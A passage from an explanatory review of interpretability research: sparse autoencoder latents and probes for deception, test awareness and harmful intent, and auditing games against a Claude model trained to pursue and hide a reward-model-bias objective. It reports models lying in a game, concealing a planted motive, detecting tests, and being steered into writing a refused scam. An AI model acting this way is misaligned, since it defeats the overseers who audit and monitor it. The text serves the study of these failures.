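DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents in a version of the game about snails and slugs. Turning down individual deception latents did not stop the model from lying about its team. The steering tool worked for at least some topics, since turning down a banana latent stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

The paper's appendix lists three exceptions. Turning down three latents together sometimes prevented the lie but made the replies much less coherent. Turning up a latent for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty admissions. Turning up a latent for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest. This last case suggests some labelled latents do affect lying, though there were few trials. The prompt also told the model to play ruthlessly to win, and a network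 may represent bluffing in a game differently from deceiving a user.

In another experiment, the same researchers did not start from deception labels. They gave 149 prompts about insider trading to a 70B Llama model and compared its latents when it made the illegal trade and when it refused. The two groups separated in plots, which the researchers interpret as a sign of ethical decision-making. But the four latents that best distinguished the groups had labels for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions, and code for executing trades.

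Those four labels describe topics and formats. They also come from an SAE for an 8B model, while the 70B model made the decisions. The smaller model's activations cannot contain the larger model's decision, so the separation must come from the text, unless the smaller model would have made similar decisions.

### Test awareness and benchmark format

A latent that seems to track awareness of being tested could instead be detecting format, because test questions usually have a distinctive format. Following earlier work, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) distinguishes three sources of test awareness: rigid formatting, memory of a known benchmark, and inference from context. Only inference from context would help a model recognise an unfamiliar test written like an ordinary request.

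The most informative experiment used supervised probes, not SAE latents. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied format and context separately for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova had a language model rewrite ordinary user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, which gave benchmark format without a test. The tests without benchmark format were opening lines from a dialogue data set. Devbunova trained the standard probe only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, and the paired probe on all four groups. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as tests.

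| Probe | Benchmark questions | Dialogue lines from a test set | Ordinary requests | Ordinary requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| Paired | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe tracked format. Rewriting ordinary requests in an academic tone, without benchmark structure, had almost no effect on the probe, and matching the lengths of the training prompts ruled out length. A latent chosen by contrasting the same two groups could easily track format too.

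Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned to recognise the context of a test, but the data do not establish this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a linear probe can usually separate any two of four distinct groups from the other two. The paired probe could therefore have learned which collections the prompts came from. An opening line of dialogue contains little sign that it belongs to a test, so the 100% score on those lines probably reflects their source or style. A better check would use new collections in new formats.

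Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test, but Devbunova cites earlier probes that consistently classified safety benchmarks as tests. Two probes for the same concept can therefore give opposite results on safety benchmarks.

The results may also depend on model size. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* argues that larger models rely more on context. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) adds controls for prompt wording and an analysis of SAE latents. If evaluation awareness does consist of several abilities, a single latent may track one and miss the others.

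### Answerability across data sets

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a latent chosen on one data set works on others. They studied *answerability*, which is whether a model can answer a question from the text and its own knowledge. They used 2,000 labelled examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, to choose single latents from SAEs for Gemma 2 and to train supervised linear probes.

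On new SQuAD questions, the best latents reached an accuracy of about 0.8 and the probe about 0.9. On other data sets, neither was consistently better. At layer 31, a few of the latents matched the probe on another set of passages and questions, and several did well on equations. Some also did reasonably well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly. But they did poorly on yes/no questions about passages.

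Each data set has its own cue to answerability. An equation is unanswerable if it contains a letter without a value, so a latent for new letters would be enough to identify it. The celebrity questions ask for the age of either a famous person or someone with an unfamiliar name, so a latent for famous names would separate them well. Each unanswerable yes/no question is paired with a passage from a different example, so a latent for mismatched subjects could detect it. None of these cues would help much with the other data sets.

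At layer 20, the dictionary contained good latents for the yes/no questions, equations and celebrities, but using SQuAD to choose latents did not find them. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets. Heindrich and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the search for latents and partly to SAEs splitting a complex concept into pieces. Another possible explanation is that the network has no general feature for answerability, and that people have given one name to several different properties.

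### A protocol for one "deception" latent

Suppose comparing honest and dishonest transcripts has produced a latent labeled "deception". The game about snails and slugs is a useful first test of it, because the researcher knows when the model is lying.

The first step is to match the wording by collecting replies that state a team in the same short sentence, using versions of the game in which either team may benefit from hiding its identity. The table shows when three kinds of latent would be active.

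| True team | Reply | Lie | Detector of the word "Snail" | Detector of the slug role | Detector of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snail | "I am a Snail" | no | active | inactive | inactive |
| Snail | "I am a Slug" | yes | inactive | inactive | active |
| Slug | "I am a Snail" | yes | active | active | active |
| Slug | "I am a Slug" | no | inactive | active | inactive |

With 100 replies of each kind, the word and role detectors would have an AUROC of 0.5, give or take 0.06. A similar value for the candidate would mean that it does not track lies in this game. A high value would mean that it responds to the mismatch between role and claim, which is not necessarily deception. One could check this by adding a round in which everyone knows that all players must name the wrong team. The claims would then be false but deceive nobody, so a latent for deception should be inactive.

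The next test changes the format, so that the model states its team in an email, a table or a structured data record, and keeps the threshold that worked in the game. If the latent is active on every data record, honest or not, it has the same fault as Devbunova's standard probe. If its values have all shifted but are still higher for lies than for honest statements, it contains useful information, though a monitor would need a different threshold for each format.

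In the paraphrase test, the experimenter has the model lie without stock phrases such as "trust me", and inserts those phrases into honest replies. As a control, the experimenter inserts unrelated phrases into other honest replies. A person who has not seen the activations should confirm that the reworded lies are still lies. If the latent misses the reworded lies and responds to the stock phrases in honest replies, it detects the phrases. If it misses the reworded lies but does not respond to the inserted phrases, it may detect one style of lying. If it detects the reworded lies but also responds to the stock phrases, it could still be used to flag replies for a closer check.

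The next step is to test the latent on a new data set with different kinds of deception, such as a trader hiding the source of a tip or a report that leaves out a failed test. This test keeps the original latent and threshold instead of searching for better ones. If the latent works only in the game, a narrower name such as "false claims about one's role" would be more accurate. If different latents detect different kinds of deception, as happened with answerability, a monitor would need several of them.

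The final test is to intervene on the latent. The researcher sets it to zero while the model replies, raises it in separate runs, and makes changes of the same size to random latents for comparison. If zeroing the candidate makes the model answer honestly and coherently, and the random changes do not, that is good evidence that the model uses this direction when it lies. If lying does not change, the latent may be active during lies without contributing to them, or other latents may have the same effect. The latent could still serve as a detector if it passed the earlier tests. If the replies become incoherent, the change was too disruptive to show what the latent does, and the researcher should try a smaller one.

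## Tests on safety tasks

A dictionary helps with safety only if people can use it for tasks such as detecting harmful requests or uncovering a hidden objective. Templeton and colleagues made the best-known case that large dictionaries contain the entries needed for such tasks, but stressed that they had not shown any of those entries to be useful in practice.

### Latents for deception, bias and dangerous content

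"Scaling Monosemanticity" trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. It found latents for security flaws in code, hidden backdoors, gender bias in professions, flattery, secrecy, treacherous turns, biological weapons and scam emails. The latent for security flaws was not just detecting a few words, because it was active on flawed code, on general discussion of such flaws, and on pictures of people getting past security measures, although the SAE was trained only on text.

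To test whether latents affect the model's output, the researchers held each one at a multiple of its highest observed value while the model wrote. At five times that value, the latent for security flaws made the model write a program that reserved one byte too little memory. At ten times, the latent for scam emails made the model write a scam it otherwise refused to write. Interventions this strong show that a latent can produce a behaviour, but not that the model relies on the latent at its ordinary values.

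In one experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it cannot do, and the model falsely claimed that it had. Among the latents active just before the reply, they noticed one for inner conflict and dilemmas. Holding it at twice its highest value made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The researchers say they might not have predicted this latent, and they consider such surprises a main advantage of methods that don't use labels. But they knew which reply was untruthful before they looked at the latents, and inner conflict is not the same as lying.

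The researchers found most of the safety-relevant latents by writing a prompt about a concept and checking which latents were most active on it. The top latents often reflected syntax, punctuation or particular words instead of the concept. They therefore used several prompts, kept the latents that were active on all of them, and discarded any that were also active on prompts without the concept. For the security latent, they fitted a linear classifier to how strongly the latents activated on secure and flawed code. These methods all use labels to select latents, since a prompt written to contain deception is a labelled example. The results are therefore better evidence of recovering known concepts than of discovering new ones.

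*Attribution*, another of their search methods, ranks latents by their estimated effect on the output instead of their strength. If g is the model's preference for one next word over another, the attribution of latent j is

aⱼ = zⱼ (dⱼ · ∇g)

Here zⱼ is the latent's strength, dⱼ is its direction, and the gradient ∇g measures how quickly g changes as the activation moves in each direction. Templeton and colleagues tried this on a sentence asking for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California were among the five with the largest effect on the answer, "Sacramento", but ranked 70th and 97th by strength. Latents can therefore rank very differently by strength and by effect on the output, although the researchers admit that they picked a favourable example.

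Attribution requires an output to explain but no labelled examples of a concept. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, the latent with the highest attribution for "cannot" in the refusal was a general harm latent, active on texts about drugs, card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Attribution is a promising way to avoid dominant surface features, but only when the model's output reveals something worth explaining. A model that concealed an objective perfectly would produce no such output.

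### Which concepts get a latent

Templeton and colleagues tested how complete the dictionaries were by searching them for whole families of concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in a sample of text similar to the SAE's training data.

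A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live latents, so a concept had an even chance if it was mentioned a little less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live latents for an even chance. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding every feature with their method would take more computing power than training the model did.

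This rule fits the earlier calculation in which an SAE allocates latents by frequency. It is harder to apply to safety-relevant concepts because the researchers measured it on single words, which are easy to count. Stories about deception are common, so a latent for the topic is unsurprising. It is harder to count how often an assistant in a text conceals its own plan, and the SAEs' training data included no text in the chat format the model uses with users. If the network represents its own deception with the same feature as a character's, the stories are enough for the SAE to learn that feature. Otherwise, the relevant examples may be too rare or missing.

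A dictionary may still be more practical than a probe when examples are scarce. In a few cases, the researchers reused the prompts that had helped them find a latent, subtracting the activations on the negative prompts from those on the positive ones. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the top-activating examples, and most did not steer the model as expected. With only one or two prompts on each side, the subtraction also captures unrelated differences between the prompts. A dictionary limits the choice to directions that recur across a large body of text.

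### Harmful intent in unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether this advantage holds on a practical task with plenty of labeled examples. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests that included a *jailbreak*, wording designed to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

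The researchers expected SAEs to help most on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe can use any direction in the activations, including ones that reflect accidental differences between the two training classes. A probe limited to a few SAE latents should have less opportunity to rely on such differences, if the latents correspond to real concepts.

The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, two of the collections in Rumbelow's experiment with harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues made the task harder by changing both classes. They added jailbreaks to harmful requests to make them look less harmful, and placed other harmful-looking requests inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a harmful request. Vocabulary alone is a much weaker cue in such data because the same alarming words can appear in both classes.

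The unfamiliar test set used different collections, including prompts that look harmful but are not. It also had new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating a request in capital letters. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 unfamiliar test examples, with activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. These were the results:

| Probe | On familiar data | On unfamiliar data |
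|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | nearly perfect | nearly perfect |
| One SAE latent | could not fit the training data | not competitive |
| About 20 SAE latents | fitted the training data and generalised to similar data | distinctly worse than the linear probe |

The activations therefore contained the information, but no single latent recovered it. Twenty latents together did well on familiar data, similar to the earlier example in which many latents each carry part of a concept. Smith and colleagues leave open why no single latent was enough. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the linear probe combines many features and the SAE is working correctly. Alternatively, the model may have such a feature, but the SAE failed to learn it.

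Another test shows that choosing the wrong latents was not the whole problem. The researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ instead of the activation h. For any probe direction w,

w · h = w · ĥ + w · (h − ĥ)

The last term is the part of the probe's output that the reconstruction ĥ leaves out. On unfamiliar data, the probe on ĥ did significantly worse than the probe on h, so the SAE's error must have contained useful information about harmful intent.

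The training data also mattered. The first SAEs were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Further training on chat transcripts closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Some of the gap therefore came from what the original training data left out, and better-chosen data might reduce it further.

The SAE did help in one way. Its latents revealed accidental differences in format between the two collections that nobody had noticed, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the main comparison. They acknowledge that this somewhat favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the brackets.

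### Sparse probes in other difficult conditions

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on SAE latents in four conditions where labels are less helpful: few examples, a rare class, some wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. All four can arise in safety monitoring, and they expected a dictionary of meaningful latents to help.

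SAE probes beat the baselines on some individual data sets. But two equally good methods would each win about half the time by chance, so looking only at the wins could easily make one seem better. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods improved accuracy. They found no way of combining them that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone.

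SAEs also seemed to help with finding accidental correlations and badly labelled data, until simple baselines achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which early results favoured SAEs, but the improvement disappeared once the researchers had looked hard for a strong alternative. They had wanted SAEs to perform better, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain this. The DeepMind team's discovery of the brackets is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than it first appears, and Smith and colleagues say they could plausibly have found the problem without an SAE.

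Neither study shows that the latents are meaningless. A sparse probe could lose to a linear probe even with an excellent dictionary, because the linear probe learns its direction from the labels, while the latents were fixed before anyone chose the task.

### Whether probing is a fair test

In a discussion of the DeepMind results, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks raises the stronger objection that even if an SAE broke activations perfectly into understandable parts, he would not necessarily expect a sparse probe on those parts to generalise better than a linear probe. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and they might not, however good the SAE is.

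A dictionary can be correct and still work poorly for detecting new kinds of harm. For example, suppose a perfect dictionary has separate latents for fraud, weapons, drugs and hacking but none for harm in general. A probe limited to 20 latents will use those that cover the harms in its training set, so it will miss new kinds. A linear probe may find a direction that all harms share.

A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but a large gap suggests that the SAE failed to find the right concepts. Developers need to detect harmful intent, so the gap is a practical problem whether the fault lies with the SAE or with the assumption that harmful intent is a single concept. The team member also said that many results together led to the change of view about SAEs. Smith and colleagues have since lowered the priority of basic SAE research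 but kept SAEs as one tool among others.

Another commenter suggested that the model's own concept of harm might differ slightly from the researchers' labels. If the two had a correlation of 0.98, a latent could represent the model's concept exactly and still look imperfect. This could explain small errors, but it cannot explain the result for single latents. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and errors evenly split between them, a correlation of 0.98 means that the two concepts disagree on only 1% of examples, so a latent for the model's concept would have fitted the training data almost perfectly. The model's concept would have to be quite different from the researchers' to explain the result. The commenter also proposed predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse, which would avoid the problem of human labels.

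### Searching for a planted motive

In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective, and an auditor who does not know the objective investigates the model. Marks and colleagues introduced this game in 2025. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used it to compare several tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

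The target is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose goal is to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a chatbot's replies during training. It was first trained on text that included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford paper. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so.

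The auditor has to find the cause of the odd behaviour, and noticing a quirk such as the chocolate is not enough. To win, the auditor has to establish in the report that the model knows these biases are documented in reward models. This resembles the difference between a surface feature and a safety-relevant concept, because each quirk is visible in the output but the motive that connects them is not.

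In earlier experiments, automated auditors could win the game with an SAE trained on the target's own training data, which contained the made-up documents, but failed with an SAE trained on data without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching the training data. Marks likewise notes that ordinary semantic search, which retrieves documents by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline in the game.

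For the new experiments, the researchers trained an SAE on general data only. It did not reliably help the auditor in any condition. It had latents for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but the auditors did not report finding one for bias in reward models. This fits the frequency rule, since ordinary text contains far more recipes than discussions of reward models.

### Turning activations into sentences

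The new tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), replaces the dictionary with written explanations. It has two parts, each of which begins as a copy of the model under study. The *verbaliser* V receives an activation and writes a text about it. The *reconstructor* R receives only that text and tries to reproduce the activation. Training makes the following loss small on average:

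loss = ‖h − R(t)‖², where t is a text that V writes for h

This loss doesn't require the text to be understandable. The two parts could end up using a private code, and some early versions did produce garbled text. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised large departures from that starting point. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance. Paraphrasing an explanation or translating it into French reduced this only slightly, so the information was mostly in the meaning of the text.

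Unlike a fixed dictionary, an NLA does not need a dedicated entry to describe a rare concept, because a few words can be combined to describe almost anything. Its descriptions still favour salient features, because the loss is a squared error, which falls most when the verbaliser mentions whatever changes the activation most.

In the auditing game in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the target's training data found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs. Auditors without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in the reply, applied the NLA to that reply, and read in the NLA's output that the behaviour was a known bias of reward models.

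When auditors could search only the first collection of training text, they often typed "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately, and having an NLA brought no benefit. Auditors who could also search the later training data did worse, apparently because they assumed the problem had arisen at that stage and looked mainly there. The NLA did improve their success rate.

Some features of the experiment make the 12% to 15% hard to carry over to a real audit:

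- The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.
- Another Claude model graded the reports. The researchers found that an earlier version of the grading instructions gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, and they added a clause to correct this. They also checked the grader against 22 reports that they had graded by hand. The change is reasonable, but it affects the success rate of the tool that produces most of such evidence.
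- Every run investigated a model that did have a hidden motive. The game does not measure how often an auditor would report one in an ordinary model.

Repeating the audit would not solve the last problem, because the team would have no grader who knows the answer and could identify a correct report. If each run has an independent 12% chance of success, ten runs have a 72% chance of producing at least one correct report, but most of the ten would still be wrong.

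It is also unclear whether the phrase "reward model bias" came from the activation or from the verbaliser. The NLA's training data did not include the made-up documents, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, which had learned from them. When it received an activation about chocolate in a recipe, it could have added the explanation from what it had learned in those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that NLA training brought out what the target had already learned, but accept that a verbaliser could in principle infer more than an activation contains. The clue is useful to an auditor either way, but it would be stronger evidence that the activation represented the motive if the same verbaliser did not mention reward models when it read activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5.

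### Invented details and real discoveries

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text that produced an activation. An explanation for a passage on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Another, for a rhyme about a rabbit, quoted a nonexistent line about a white jacket.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller Claude model check the statements in the explanations against the original text. Statements about the general theme were correct more often than statements about specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement from an explanation usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual errors. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction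 improved.

These checks cover only statements about the text. A claim that the model is trying to mislead a grader can't be checked against the text, and nobody knows whether the same signs of reliability apply to it. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for recurring themes and looks for independent evidence before relying on them.

In one case, such evidence helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, a flaw that nobody had planted. In one conversation, the NLA's explanations repeatedly described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the model replied in Russian. The user had mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated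 question with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples. This is better evidence of discovery than the auditing game because nobody knew the answer at the start, although the concept was a language rather than a hidden objective.

The evidence on test awareness is less direct, because nobody can observe what the model believes. For each transcript, the researchers produced explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's replies, and counted the transcript as aware if at least one explanation indicated a test. Anthropic reports awareness by this measure on 26% of problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and less than 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website. If explanations within a transcript were independent, only about 0.6% of them would need to indicate a test for 26% of transcripts to count as aware, so the measure depends heavily on how many tokens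 the researchers sample.

The rate also fell or stayed the same when a model rewrote test questions to look more realistic. One rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the laboratory. This result is expected whether the NLA detects test awareness or benchmark format, because the rewrite removes both. Devbunova's probes, discussed earlier, had the same problem. The researchers instructed their grader to ignore explanations that only described a question's format, and its decisions matched those of two researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. This makes the grader less likely to count format as test awareness, but the verbaliser could still describe a question as a test because of its format.

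In a separate experiment that kept the format unchanged, adding a direction for test awareness to the model's activations raised the NLA's measure, and subtracting the direction lowered it. However, the researchers obtained this direction by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with one that did not, so it could represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about the present situation.

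### Cancelling what two sets have in common

Comparing two sets of activations can reduce the influence of surface features without naming the concept of interest. Suppose that a feature shifts activations by s along its own direction and is present in a fraction p of set A and q of set B. It then contributes

s(p − q)

to the difference between the two averages. If p = q, the contribution is zero, however strong the feature is.

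Suppose two models each use list format in half of their replies, and the format has strength 6 in their activations. A hidden objective has strength 2 and affects one in ten of model A's replies but none of model B's. Within model A, format has a variance of 9 and the objective only 0.36, so k-means and PCA would favour format. Format contributes nothing to the difference between the two models' mean activations, while the objective contributes 0.2.

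The cancellation is only approximate in a finite sample. With 1,000 replies from each model, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.13 along the format direction, not much less than 0.2. But the typical error along the objective's direction is only about 0.02, so dividing each difference by its typical error makes the objective stand out clearly. Giving both models the same texts works even better, because any format that comes from the text is then identical for both.

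Rumbelow used this approach in the search for a hidden word described earlier, running the same transcripts through a trained model and its original version. Templeton and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, using negative prompts to rule out latents for shared syntax, which are active on both kinds of prompt.

A comparison does not remove surface features that differ between the sets. If training gives a model a hidden objective and also makes its replies longer, both changes will appear, and the longer replies may be more obvious. The comparison also needs a reference model without the objective. Developers usually have an earlier version of a model, but this does not help if that version already had the objective. A comparison through a dictionary can reveal only differences that the dictionary represents. An SAE trained on the original model's activations may have no latent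 for something that later training added, which is one reason the DeepMind team tried further training on chat data.

### Checking preference data before training

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares two sets of replies instead of two models. Developers often train chatbots on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled. The labels don't include reasons, so a model may learn to prefer flattery or elaborate formatting along with correct answers.

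Their method uses a statistical test to find SAE latents that differ between preferred and rejected replies. A person then reviews the corresponding concepts and decides which ones the model should not learn. The labels mark which reply was preferred, not which concepts it contains, so the method can suggest a concept that nobody had in mind, provided it is related to the preference.

The test has to correct for the number of latents. In a dictionary with 73,728 latents, about 3,700 would pass a 5% significance threshold by chance even if the two sets did not differ. A real difference may also be trivial, but differences in surface features are useful here because excessive formatting is one of the faults developers want to catch.

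Bhalla and colleagues applied this approach to Dolci, a widely used public collection of preference data, and found that training on the data made a model easier to jailbreak. They also report that the collection encourages flattery. The jailbreak result describes the model's behavior after training, and it could hold even if no single latent represents jailbreaks.

Once a person has rejected a concept, there are several ways to keep the model from learning it. One changes the reward r for a reply to

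r′ = r − λs

where s measures how strongly the reply expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. Others remove some of the training examples, add a prompt that explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, or steer the activations. In a test with planted traits, such as overconfidence and cheerfulness, the researchers changed the data for 5% of the prompts so that training would teach the trait. Their corrections then substantially reduced it, although removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits that affected a whole reply. The researchers obtained the direction for each trait from a separate set of examples, so this test measures how well the corrections work on a known concept, not whether the method would have discovered it.

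### Discovery as a separate use

*Position*, the 2025 paper mentioned earlier, argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. That would explain why they do worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent, a known concept for which researchers have thousands of labelled examples.

The argument makes the negative results on probing less damaging, but it does not by itself show that SAEs discover safety-relevant concepts. In the tests above, the clearest unplanned discoveries with SAEs were the brackets in the DeepMind team's data and the faults in Dolci, all of which concern training or test data. The latent for inner conflict came from a reply already known to be untruthful, and the SAE did not help find the hidden motive in the auditing game. In the discussion with Marks, a member of the DeepMind team accepts that most of the impressive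 uses of SAEs are in discovery and suggesting hypotheses. The team member leans towards making this the field's main focus, but sees good arguments on both sides.

Marks attributes about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases in which people know the concept but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model may answer with what it believes or with what it thinks the user believes. If these answers match on every question people can check, labelled examples can't show which one the model is giving.

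The earlier case in which every harmful request is a numbered list has the same problem. But an SAE can be trained on a much wider range of text, which will include harmless lists and harmful text that isn't a list. If the SAE learns separate latents for lists and harm, a person can read the top examples for each and keep only the harm latent. The extra information comes from the wider data and the person's judgement, not from additional labels.

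Marks and others used dictionary latents to correct a classifier that predicted professions from biographies and had learned to rely on gender. A person identified the latents related to gender and removed their influence, without any labelled data that separated gender from profession. However, deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concedes that the task was easier than expected and that he is now less confident that the method will work on more complicated correlations. Individual words in the biographies made gender obvious, and a model's beliefs about its user may lack such cues. The method also requires the dictionary to represent the two concepts separately, and the DeepMind team found no single latent in Gemma 2 that isolated harmful intent.
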